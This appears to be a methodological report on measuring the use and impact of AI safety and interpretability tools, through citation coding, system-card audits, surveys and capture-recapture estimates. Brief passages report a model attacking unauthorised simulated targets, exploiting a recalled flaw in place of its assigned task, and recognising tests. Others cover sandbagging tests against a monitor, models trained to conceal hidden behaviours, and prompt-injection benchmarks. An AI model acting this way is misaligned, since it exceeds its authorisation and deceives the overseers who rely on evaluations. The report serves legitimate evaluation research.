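| Codex | 18 of 18 | 66 of 84 (79%) | 84 | 0.09 |
| NotebookLM | 18 of 18 | 65 of 84 (77%) | 83 | 0.09 |
| Claude Code | 18 of 18 | 34 of 84 (40%) | 52 | 0.34 |

All three tools found all 18 real discussions, but they reported between 52 and 84. Newer models may do better, and it is probably harder to judge whether a discussion is substantial than whether someone ran a program. Overcounting is still a concern, because the same tendency would lead a tool to count background citations as uses.

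Models have done better on narrower questions. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), models were asked to list the graphics processors that each paper's authors had used, ignoring hardware mentioned only in related work. Judged against human answers, about 92 per cent of the names DeepSeek-V3.2 gave were correct, and it found about 95 per cent of the names it should have. Identifying the software that a paper's authors ran is a similar task. For the broader task of labelling citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning, *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.60 between a model and the majority of three people.

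Small error rates grow when a paper contains many citations. Trišović and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini classify each citing sentence, and counted a paper as an adopter if at least one sentence indicated adoption. The model wrongly labelled about 4.6 per cent of background sentences as use or customisation. If its errors are independent, the chance that a paper with $n$ background sentences is wrongly counted is

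$$1-(1-0.046)^n$$

That is about 5 per cent for one sentence but 38 per cent for ten. Without a correction, the model's labels would have overstated adoption by 22 per cent and customisation by 124 per cent. Asking the model one question about the whole paper avoids this build-up of errors, but that method needs to be tested separately.

The hand-coded sample from the worked example can provide both the test and the correction. Suppose a model labels 132 of the 400 papers, or 33 per cent, as having run the library. In the 100 papers that people coded, it caught 21 of the 23 real users ($s=0.913$) and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 77 papers ($f=0.130$). If $q$ is the share that the model flagged, the corrected share is

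$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.33-0.130}{0.913-0.130}\approx0.26$$

The estimate falls from 132 papers to about 102, which has its own interval because $s$ is estimated from only 23 papers. Making the model quote the sentence that supports each label also helps, because a person can judge that sentence in seconds instead of searching the whole paper. Al Kalbani and colleagues used a script to check such quotations and found that all of those from Codex and Claude Code were genuine, while NotebookLM had altered 7 of its 101.

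### TransformerLens in the literature

Surveys of interpretability research tend to organise the field by technique instead of counting the tools that researchers use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tags more than 200 papers by the methods used to find and alter parts of a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) records each paper's model type, technique and scale, and whether open code is available, but not which library the authors ran. Nakauchi calls TransformerLens and NNsight standard libraries but gives no figures for their use. A survey team that has already collected 200 papers could add a column for software with little extra work.

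As an example of coding such papers, the table below classifies the passage in which each of seven papers introduces TransformerLens. The seven papers are all the results of one search for surveys of interpretability tools. They include *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of how models store and use knowledge.

| Paper | Where TransformerLens appears | Class |
|---|---|---|
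| *FlexModel* | Related work, with its drawbacks | Comparison |
| *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* | List of interpretability tools | Background |
| *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* | Appendix on tools | Background |
| *The Quest for the Right Mediator* | Paragraph on tools in related work | Background |
| *nnterp* | Background on earlier libraries | Background |
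| *Interpreto* | Appendix on related libraries | Background |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* | Introduction to circuit analysis | Background |

None of the seven passages shows anyone running TransformerLens, though all seven papers would add to its citation count. We can't use this sample to estimate how many citing papers ran the library, because a search for surveys favours papers that describe tools over papers that use them. Even in a random sample, finding no use in seven papers would be consistent with a true share as high as 35 per cent. The authors may also have run TransformerLens elsewhere in their work, so a coder would have to check the methods, appendices and code before recording any of these papers as non-use.

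A sound estimate of TransformerLens use would take a random sample of 100 from all the papers that cite or name it. Papers that used the library through SAELens should be reported separately. They may not mention TransformerLens, so finding them requires a second search for SAELens and then checking each paper's code.

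## Checking whether tools affect safety decisions

Research papers can show that someone ran a tool, but they seldom show whether the result changed an AI company's plans. Most of the public evidence on that is in system cards (the safety reports that developers publish for their models) and in evaluation reports from government institutes. An auditor can search these documents in much the same way as research papers, but also has to find out what the developer decided and why.

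### How to audit a system card

The auditor should decide which releases to count before searching for any tool. Starting with a search for "Inspect" would leave out the model cards that don't mention it. A developer's own index is a good starting point. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 28 cards for Gemini models, ten of them dated between July and November 2026. Several of the ten are for image or audio models, so the auditor needs a rule on whether to include those.

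The dates show when Google last updated each card, which may be long after it released the model. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card is dated June 2025, but the model was out by 2 April, when Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release. A week later, Google still hadn't published a card. According to Fortune, Google later said it would publish a fuller safety report only once per model family. OpenAI didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, so it published no safety report for it. Releases without a report should stay on the list as "no report". Dropping them would make published testing look more common than it is, and recording them as "no tests" would go beyond the evidence.

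Cards also change after publication, so the auditor should save a dated copy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. By the end of the month, OpenAI had clarified how its alignment tests related to training, corrected scores on HealthBench (its own open test of medical answers) and added two appendices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic added a credit to the Center for AI Safety for its part in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). An auditor counting the center's contributions from the first version would have missed this one.

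As with papers, the search needs to include every name a tool goes by. VCT is a set of 322 questions from the non-profit SecureBio about fixing problems in virology experiments. The card reports OpenAI's results on the test under "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" and SecureBio's elsewhere under "VCT". A search for "VCT" alone would find only SecureBio's run.

For each tool found, the auditor records the page and the answers to five questions:

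- Who ran it: the developer, an outside tester or the tool's own makers?
- Which form did they run: the released version, a modified one or an internal one?
- Does the text show that they ran it, or does it only mention the tool?
- Did they give a result?
- Does the text tie a decision to that result, either as the only reason or as one of several?

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) has a layout that an auditor of open tools could use, with an added column for safety decisions. It compares seven developers and gives the names of their tests, the level of detail and the page numbers. It lists at least ten biology and chemistry tests for Claude 4 Opus, including VCT and part of the LAB-Bench collection, and none for DeepSeek R1.

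The last of the five questions, whether a tool affected a safety decision, is the hardest to answer. Naming a test is evidence that someone ran it, but a company may run the same tests before every release and never act on the results. It may also cite a result only to justify a choice it had already made. The evidence is most convincing when the company set a threshold in advance or decided that a test result could stop a release. For example, OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" that Astra models had to go through before wider use inside the company. Searching for words such as "threshold", "blocking" and "therefore" is a quick way to find such cases.

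Comparing a developer's successive cards can also show which tools it has dropped. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes this kind of comparison for reporting practices, using four earlier Anthropic cards as well as cards from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI, for example, stopped using CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, because its models had become too good at it. If fewer cards mention a tool, the reason may therefore be that it has become too easy, not that developers thought it was badly made.

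### The 2024 baseline

The most thorough count so far is *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. Röttger and colleagues started with 44 datasets they already knew, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found the remaining 49 by following references.

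They then checked which of these datasets developers had used. They took the top 50 entries as of 25 July 2024 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Grouping versions of the same model left 29 releases, 16 proprietary and 13 with downloadable weights. For each release, they read the technical report, blog post or model card.

Developers gave quantitative safety results for 16 of the 29 releases. For 13 releases, they reported results on at least one open dataset. Undisclosed proprietary data played a part in 11 of the 16, and was the only safety data for three of them: Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3. These figures imply the following breakdown:

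| Safety data behind the published results | Releases |
|---|---|
| Open datasets, with no undisclosed data | 5 |
| Open datasets and undisclosed data | 8 |
| Undisclosed data only | 3 |
| No safety results published | 13 |

Developers used open data for 13 of all 29 releases (45 per cent) and 13 of the 16 with safety results (81 per cent). The higher figure suggests that developers who publish safety results usually include some open data. But reporting only that figure would hide the 13 releases without safety results, including GPT-4o, the highest-ranked model at the time.

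Developers used only 14 of the open datasets, and six of those appeared in just one release. The most popular, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and appeared in eight releases. BBQ, a test of social bias, appeared in six, and AnthropicRedTeam, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts appeared in three each. Röttger and colleagues point out that developers often present TruthfulQA as a test of ability instead of safety, so the count of 13 releases depends partly on whether the coder classifies it as a safety test.

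Developers used 14 of the 144 open safety datasets, or about 10 per cent, but the 144 include datasets released after the July 2024 leaderboard, which those developers couldn't have used. Only 85 existed by the end of 2023, and 14 is about 16 per cent of those. The share of available datasets that they used probably lies between these figures. It is low either way, but this doesn't necessarily mean that developers ignored the rest. New datasets take time to become known, and developers have good reason to keep using old ones, because they allow comparison with earlier models. The five most popular datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022.

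Röttger and colleagues also examined nine collections of tests that people use to compare models. Six were general: HELM Classic, HELM Instruct, the Open LLM Leaderboard, RewardBench, the LM Evaluation Harness and BIG-Bench. The other three, TrustLLM, HELM Safety and the LLM Safety Leaderboard, focused on safety. The nine collections included 26 open safety datasets in total, but 17 appeared in only one collection. TruthfulQA was in four, RealToxicityPrompts, BBQ, ETHICS, XSTest and DoNotAnswer were in three each, and the remaining three datasets were in two each. TrustLLM included 11 of the datasets, five of which were in no other collection.

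Inclusion in a collection such as TrustLLM can matter more to a dataset's maker than a mention in a system card. Everyone who runs all of TrustLLM also runs the 11 datasets inside it, though they may name only TrustLLM in their report. An auditor who searches for a dataset should therefore also search for the collections that include it, and record uses of those collections as indirect use of the dataset.

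The choice of releases limits what the baseline can show. A leaderboard based on users' votes favours general chatbots from large companies, and all 29 releases came from industry. A hospital that tests a small medical model, or a start-up that adapts Llama, would not be in the sample. A company with several releases is also counted more than once, so the six releases with BBQ results may come from fewer than six companies.

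The figures also depend on what developers report publicly. A developer may have run XSTest and left out the result, or included XSTest questions in a private test set. The figures are therefore a lower bound on how many developers ran open datasets. The number of developers whose release decisions were influenced by the results could be lower, because Röttger and colleagues counted published results without checking whether any had affected a release.

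### A small sample from 2026

A sample from June to October 2026 can show how reporting has changed, though it is too small for percentages. It consists of passages about outside tests from the OpenAI and Anthropic cards above, Anthropic's next card, a Google report and a government assessment of an open-weight model. A tool missing from these passages may still appear elsewhere in the same documents.

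OpenAI's biology tests come closest to showing that results affected a decision. The company classed GPT-6 Astra as "High", the level at which a model could give meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological threats. This level requires extra safeguards. OpenAI based the decision mainly on four tests, with thresholds taken from the scores of human experts:

| Test | Origin | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
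|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | SecureBio | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Adapted from a FutureHouse dataset | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, unpublished | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra should count as High because three of the four scores were above their thresholds when refusals counted as correct. An auditor can therefore record that the decision depended on the set of tests, but can't conclude from this that each test mattered. The only score not above its threshold was for ProtocolQA, a published dataset of laboratory problems that OpenAI had rewritten to remove the multiple-choice answers. Removing VCT would still have left two of three scores above their thresholds. The treatment of refusals made more difference than either of these tests, because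 only two of the four scores would have been above their thresholds if refusals hadn't counted as correct.

VCT also shows why an auditor should record who owns a test and who can get it. A test from an outside organisation isn't open unless others can get it, and biology tests often have access restrictions. An auditor should check SecureBio's terms before counting VCT as an open safety tool.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI used four public benchmarks (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro and SRE-Bench), two internal ones and expert assessments. It concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI cited the public benchmarks among its reasons, but readers can't tell from the card how much the benchmarks influenced the decision and how much the experts did. OpenAI had also tightened its controls after a security incident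 involving earlier models, so it might have added some of the new safeguards anyway.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. An auditor should record the public and internal versions separately, because a company that writes its own version still uses the benchmark's design but may eventually stop running the original.

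The same problem comes up with several other tools in the card:

| Tool or method | What happened | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI ran the public tasks | Released version |
| ExploitBench, internal port | OpenAI replaced the flaws with newer ones | Internal version |
| ExploitGym with decoys | OpenAI planted forbidden targets in the hardest tasks to see if Astra would attack them | Modified version |
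| WMDP | OpenAI took 400 questions about dangerous knowledge and told the model to fail on purpose, to test whether a monitor would notice | Released dataset, new purpose |
| Inspect Petri | The UK AI Security Institute simulated an agent's tools with "an internal version" | Internal version |
| Activation monitoring | OpenAI is considering it as a way to oversee future models | Method only |

The last row is about interpretability, because activation monitoring means watching a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. It isn't evidence that OpenAI uses TransformerLens or any other released library. No released interpretability tool appears in the sampled passages. Gemma Scope's absence is unsurprising, because its SAEs fit only Gemma models. An auditor checking whether Gemma Scope has affected a safety decision should start with Google's Gemma cards and companies that build products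 on Gemma.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out two days before OpenAI's, and it also names ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic reports that it widened the safety margin in its safeguards because the model was better at hacking. This links the decision to the cyber assessment as a whole, so an auditor shouldn't credit ExploitBench alone. The June card also includes a result on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often hidden instructions in outside text mislead a model. OpenAI used a Gray Swan test too, with 1,810 attacks. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent against its predecessor.

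The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has headings for "additional static evaluations" in biology and chemistry, and for independent testing in several areas. An auditor can use these headings to decide where to search, but they aren't evidence that Google ran any particular tool.

Two of the largest developers now report on some of the same outside tests, whereas choices in 2024 were scattered. But the samples aren't comparable. Röttger and colleagues left out tests of general ability, datasets that include images and datasets for models that write code. Their rules would exclude ExploitBench and VCT. Of the tests in OpenAI's card, WMDP most clearly matches their definition of a safety dataset. Measuring a trend would require applying the 2024 rules to a new top 50.

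### What government institutes publish

Government institutes also test models, and they can test open-weight models without the developer's help. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. A report like this can fill a gap when a developer publishes few tests of its own. It is weaker evidence about the developer's decisions, because people may already have downloaded the weights by the time the results appear. It is more likely to influence governments, or companies choosing a model.

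AISI's index of posts lists its tools and its evaluations. The tools include Inspect, the Inspect Evals collection, Inspect Scout (for analysing records of tests) and ControlArena (for experiments on keeping AI agents under control). The evaluations include tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. The one-line summaries usually give the model and the finding but not the software, so an auditor has to open each report to see what AISI ran. AISI's own runs of Inspect don't count as outside use, but any part of the Kimi K3 assessment that CAISI ran in Inspect would count.

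A finding announced after a model's release could still have affected the decision to release it. On 28 September 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects. OpenAI had released the model 25 days earlier, but OpenAI's card of 3 September includes AISI's results, and the change log doesn't list them as a later addition, so AISI probably finished the tests before release.

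OpenAI could therefore have taken the results into account, but the passage in the card doesn't describe a decision based on them. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulations when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An auditor would record the use of an internal version of Inspect Petri, a published result and no stated decision.

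Outside testers may also use a tool without naming it. Apollo Research tested Astra in six simulated settings over three days, and the passage on its work doesn't mention Inspect. But Apollo builds all its new evaluations on Inspect (see the first section), so it may well have used Inspect for these tests. The right entry is "probable", followed by an email to Apollo to check. Even confirmed use would be weak evidence that Inspect affected a safety decision. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found showed little about the model's alignment, because the tests were short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

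### Reaching private use

Developers write system cards for models that they release, so the cards can miss a tool's most important effects. If a bad result on an open test led a company to abandon a model, the company might never publish a card, and the public would not learn that the test had affected the decision. Companies also test early versions, choose between suppliers and train staff without publishing anything. Often the only way to learn about such use is to ask the companies.

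Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that supports open AI development, about safety practices in 2024, including which tools they used. Some respondents named "homegrown internal tools", which a search of public records could not have found. Respondents' most common request was for better safety evaluations, because many didn't trust the existing benchmarks.

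The survey is less useful for estimating how many organisations use a tool. Spisak and colleagues refer to 100 members in one place and 110 responses in another, so some organisations may have answered more than once. About half the respondents came from large companies, which made up only 19 per cent of the Alliance's members. Members chose whether to respond, and those interested in safety probably had more reason to. Staff from Meta and IBM, which both publish safety tools, led the working group behind the survey, so users of those tools may have been more likely to hear about it.

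An analyst can correct for the mix of organisations. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents from large companies use a tool, but only 20 per cent of the others do. With equal numbers from each group, the survey would show 40 per cent. Weighting the groups by their share of the membership gives

$$0.19\times60+0.81\times20\approx28\ \text{per cent}$$

This correction can't account for self-selection within each group, which could matter a lot when many members don't reply. If 100 of 140 organisations replied once each and 40 of them used the tool, the true share could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of the non-respondents used it, to 57 per cent, if all of them did. Reminders to the 40 non-respondents would narrow that range more than another hundred responses from an open link on social media.

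Interviews are better than a large survey for studying decisions about the most capable models, because only a few companies make those decisions. An investigator could approach every developer in the system-card audit, whether or not its cards mention the tool. The investigator could also contact people who have opened issues on the tool's repository, but should treat them as a separate group because they are known users. Public claims of private use can provide further names. Spisak and colleagues say that dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use the LM Evaluation Harness internally. Those organisations would be good to contact, but the claim doesn't show what any of them did with the results.

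"Do you use Inspect?" is a poor opening question, because someone who tried it once in 2024 can truthfully say yes. It is better to ask about the most recent occasion:

1. When did your team last run this tool, on which model, and which version of the tool was it?
2. What did you want to find out, and what result did you get?
3. What else did you consider using, and what would you have done if this tool hadn't existed?
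4. Who received the result, and what decision did they have to make?
5. What did they decide, and what would they have done if the result had been the opposite?

Suppose an engineer replies that her team ran Inspect two weeks ago to see how often a new model obeyed hidden instructions on web pages, and the model obeyed them in 12 of 200 tests. The product manager had planned to switch on web browsing that week, but postponed it until the team had added a filter. He would have gone ahead if the model had never obeyed the instructions. This is good evidence that a test result affected a decision. If she adds that the team would otherwise have spent a week adapting its own test script, Inspect's contribution may have been the week it saved. Estimating that contribution is a separate task.

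Another engineer might say that his team runs the same tests before every launch and puts the results in a shared folder, but that he doesn't know who reads them. That counts as regular use with no known influence. The investigator should then try to speak to the person who approves launches, who may have relied on the results without knowing which software produced them.

People tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were, and may want to please an interviewer who works for the tool's funder. A record from the time, such as a launch checklist or a message postponing a feature, helps to check their account. A company that can't share the document may be willing to confirm its date and the type of decision. If the engineer believes the test delayed the launch and the manager remembers a staffing problem, the investigator should report both accounts and not count the case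 as confirmed influence.

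## Estimating total use and the difference a tool made

Papers, public code and interviews each reveal some of a tool's users, but many users appear in more than one of these sources, so adding the totals would overstate use. A sounder method is to convert every record to the same unit, remove the duplicates, and then estimate how many users are missing from all three sources. Even a good estimate of use doesn't show how much difference the tool made, because that depends on what its users would have done without it.

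### A confirmed minimum

Suppose an investigator wants to know how many research groups ran an invented interpretability library in 2025. The searches described in earlier sections produce these figures:

| Source | Raw count | Groups that ran the library |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose authors ran it | 150 papers | 120 |
| Public repositories that call it | 210 repositories | 90 |
| PyPI | 240,000 downloads | Unknown |

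Papers and repositories can be traced to groups through their named authors or owners, but downloads need a conversion factor, and a guessed one can dominate the result. Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026), a study of the free biological databases run by the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), converted 41 million IP addresses into about 520,000 users, mainly by dividing by 80, a ratio from a 2010 analysis of web traffic. Three smaller corrections, for other ways of getting the data, shared addresses and hybrid working, almost cancelled out. More recent research suggests a ratio nearer 40, which would double the number of users. An investigator without a measured ratio of downloads to groups should leave downloads out of the total and use them only to check the trend.

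Thirty groups appear on both lists, so there are 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 separate groups. This is the confirmed minimum, and anyone can check it against the papers and the code.

### Estimating the groups on neither list

The overlap between the two searches helps estimate how many groups both missed. Biologists count animals in the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch, tag and release some animals, then later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably included about a third of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used this method to estimate the number of faults in a large program and the number of papers on a topic.

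In the invented case, the paper search found 30 of the 90 groups with public code, or one third. If it found a third of all groups, its 120 groups imply a total of 360:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{120\times 90}{30}=360$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of groups on both. The estimate consists of 180 confirmed groups and 180 unseen ones.

The simple formula tends to run high when the overlap is small, so many studies use Chapman's version, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1)-1$, which gives 354. Its variance is approximately

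$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

The standard error is therefore about 44, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 268 to 440 groups. That interval covers only chance variation in who ended up on each list. It assumes that the method's four conditions hold, which *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out for two lists:

- **The population is closed.** Both lists must cover the same groups over the same period. Comparing papers from 2025 with code from 2022 would shrink the overlap and inflate the estimate.
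- **Matching is correct.** If the investigator fails to connect six groups' papers with their GitHub accounts, the overlap falls from 30 to 24 and the estimate rises to 450.
- **Every group has the same chance of appearing on a given list.** A large laboratory with ten papers is easier to find than a student with one.
- **The lists are independent.** Being on one list must not make a group more or less likely to be on the other.

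False entries also inflate the estimate. Suppose 18 of the 90 code groups import the tool but never use it, and none of them is on the paper list. Removing them shrinks the code list to 72 and leaves the overlap at 30, so the estimate drops from 360 to 288. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the share of true entries on the other list. Here that share is 80 per cent, and 288 divided by 0.8 is 360.

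### Why the estimate is probably too low

Independence is the condition most likely to fail, because researchers often release code to accompany a paper. Of the 120 groups with papers, 30 (25 per cent) also have public code. Another 60 groups have code but no paper. If groups without papers were as likely to publish code as those with papers, those 60 would be a quarter of 240 groups, and the total would be 360. If they were half as likely, the 60 would be an eighth of 480 groups, and the total would be 600.

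More generally, let $r$ be the number of times more likely a group is to have public code if it has a paper. Then

$$N=n_1+r\,(n_2-m)\frac{n_1}{m}=120+240\,r$$

With $r=3$, the total is 840. It can be below 360 if many groups publish code instead of papers. The two lists contain no information about $r$, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that neither independence nor equal chances can be tested directly. The investigator can at least avoid creating dependence by searching for code separately rather than following links from the papers.

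A third list helps check whether the first two are independent. Suppose 50 groups that attended a training workshop confirm that they ran the library, and 10 of them are on the paper list. These two lists give an estimate of 120 × 50 / 10 = 600 groups. The gap between 600 and 360 suggests that the paper and code lists overlap more than they would by chance, though with only 10 matches it could also be luck. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. With three, a statistician can fit models that allow for dependence between particular pairs. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* had eight such models to choose from, and these can give different totals.

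Adding more public lists will not reveal groups that cannot appear on any of them, such as a company team that never publishes. If interviews confirm four such teams, the confirmed minimum rises to 184, but the estimate of 360 still covers only groups that sometimes publish papers or code.

### What would have happened without the tool

The counterfactual effect of a tool is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. CZI EOSS asks what breakthroughs scientific software enables "that other options do not". The effect depends largely on what substitutes were available.

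METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had its own evaluation software before it started moving to Inspect, according to METR's *Vivaria* page. Both METR and Apollo Research could have kept testing models without Inspect, so the main gain was probably saved time and better features. The effort of switching reduces that gain, and Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* mentions early doubts about whether moving was worth it. Smaller users may have worse alternatives. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, argue that people would otherwise have to run unmaintained research code from many separate repositories. This is plausible, but they made the argument in a funding application, where they had a reason to emphasize the project's value.

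Other tools make work possible that would not have happened at all. A university group that can't afford to train SAEs, for example, can use Gemma Scope to study Gemma 2. Without Gemma Scope, the group would probably have done other research, perhaps on another model or on the same model with another method. In that case the release redirected the group's work without adding a paper to the field's total. Redirection can still be valuable if the new topic matters more for safety.

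Substitutes also appear over time. If TransformerLens had never existed, someone else might have released a similar library a year later. In that case, even if people used TransformerLens for a decade, its effect would be a year's head start plus any lasting difference in quality.

### Comparing users with and without access

The most direct way to estimate a tool's effect is to compare similar groups of people with and without it. Both groups must attempt the same task, and the measure of success must not depend on the tool. The main threat is selection, because teams that adopt an interpretability library early may be more skilled or better funded and would have done better work anyway.

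An experiment can remove that problem by giving the same investigator different tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

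With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. A technique meant to push the target's internal activity towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent. Some tools gave useful clues when tested alone but didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a good guess.

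These effects were measured on an AI agent looking for planted behaviours, and a human expert studying a real model might get more or less from the same tools. Such a comparison is also harder to run on a tool that everyone can already download. A funder could instead offer training or computing time to randomly chosen applicants and compare their later work with that of the other applicants. This would measure the effect of the offer rather than of using the tool, since some people who received the offer would ignore it and some who didn't would learn the tool by themselves.

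Access sometimes varies for practical reasons. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) used the gradual opening of secure data centres across the United States to study how access to confidential census data affects economists' research. Access helped researchers publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. Part of the effect came from researchers who took up related topics and methods after seeing the findings. If the findings also influence researchers in the comparison group, the difference between the groups will understate the total effect.

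### Comparing trends before and after release

When a tool is released to everyone at once, an investigator can compare the work it should help against similar work it shouldn't affect. The comparison requires several years of data from before the release, and two groups of work that would have grown at the same rate without the tool. The main threat is that one group's growth changes for some other reason.

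Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its predictions became public in July 2021. They were big news for proteins whose shape nobody had worked out, but added little for proteins that scientists had already solved by experiment. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared the growth in papers about the two kinds:

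$$\text{effect}=\frac{U_{after}/U_{before}}{S_{after}/S_{before}}-1$$

$U$ is the number of papers about previously unsolved proteins, and $S$ is the number about solved ones. Research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones. The number of new experimental structures hardly changed, and early drug research showed no detectable shift.

The two kinds of protein had followed similar trends before 2021, which supports the comparison. Something else could still have changed that year, so Hill and Stein also looked at citations. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones did, which suggests that AlphaFold was at least part of the cause.

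A relative rise can occur without an increase in total research. If there were 100 papers on each kind of protein before the release, and 110 on unsolved and 90 on solved proteins afterwards, the formula would give an effect of 22 per cent with no change in the total. Other comparisons found smaller gains in output. Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found no change in how much they published, though citations to their new projects rose by 10 per cent. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that links to AlphaFold2 were associated with 2.5 per cent more publications for researchers and 5.1 per cent more for laboratories, similar to the figures for other leading advances in the field. Google DeepMind supported that study, but Innovation Growth Lab controlled the analysis. These results are compatible, because a tool can shift scientists'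 attention to new proteins without making them more productive.

A similar study could count interpretability papers on Gemma 3 before and after Gemma Scope 2 was released, and compare them with papers on an equally popular open model that had no public SAEs. It would need to track the total number of interpretability papers and each model's share, to see whether researchers had merely switched models.

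### Asking users what they would have done

A survey is often the only affordable option for a small tool. It needs a list of users that includes occasional ones, and questions about a specific piece of work. Respondents can only guess how that work would have gone without the tool, and people who depend on the tool have the most reason to reply.

Frontier Economics received 2,563 responses from users of EMBL-EBI's databases. Of those who answered a question about working without the databases, 71 per cent said their work would be impossible or take significant extra time and effort, while 11 per cent said they could have continued with similar effort. In answer to two other questions, 67 per cent said they could neither get an equivalent of their most-used resource elsewhere nor re-create it themselves.

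The 71 per cent combines two different effects, work made possible and time saved, so a survey of safety tools should ask about them separately. Frontier Economics couldn't correct for self-selection, but it found that respondents' countries roughly matched those in the web logs. Of the users who explained how they had estimated the time they saved, 11 per cent had guessed, and another 27 per cent couldn't or wouldn't give an estimate, or found the question irrelevant.

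Estimates of the benefit in money are even less reliable. Respondents said they would pay an average of £3,352 a year to keep their access, but the median was only £89, so a few large answers account for most of the average. Scaled up to all users, willingness to pay came to £1.7 billion a year, while the value of time saved came to £11.8 billion. Some of the gap arises because many users based their willingness to pay on what they could afford, but the two totals would still give a funder very different impressions of the benefit.

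An investigator surveying teams about an interpretability library can instead reuse the previous section's interview question, asking what each team would have done without the library on its most recent project. The investigator can also ask which substitute the team would have used and how many weeks the change would have added, then check whether that substitute existed and could do the job.

### How many groups the tool affected

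Suppose the investigator surveys 60 of the groups that ran the invented library, and 15 could not have done their work without it. If the same is true of a quarter of all 360 groups, the library made work possible for 90 of them. Both the share and the total number of groups are uncertain. Sampling error alone puts the share between about 16 and 37 per cent, and the table uses a wider range because the groups that chose to reply may differ from those that didn't.

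| Total groups | 10% could not have done the work | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (confirmed minimum) | 18 | 45 | 72 |
| 360 (lists independent) | 36 | 90 | 144 |
| 600 (groups with papers twice as likely to have code) | 60 | 150 | 240 |

The number of affected groups could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 240. A funder who would renew a grant if the tool affected at least 15 groups already has enough information to decide. One who requires 100 should find out more about both inputs, since the middle estimate is just below that.

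The unseen groups may also differ from the ones in the survey. If they are mostly casual users with easy alternatives, perhaps only 10 per cent of the 180 unseen groups depended on the library, compared with 25 per cent of the 180 confirmed groups. That gives 45 + 18 = 63 dependent groups instead of 90.

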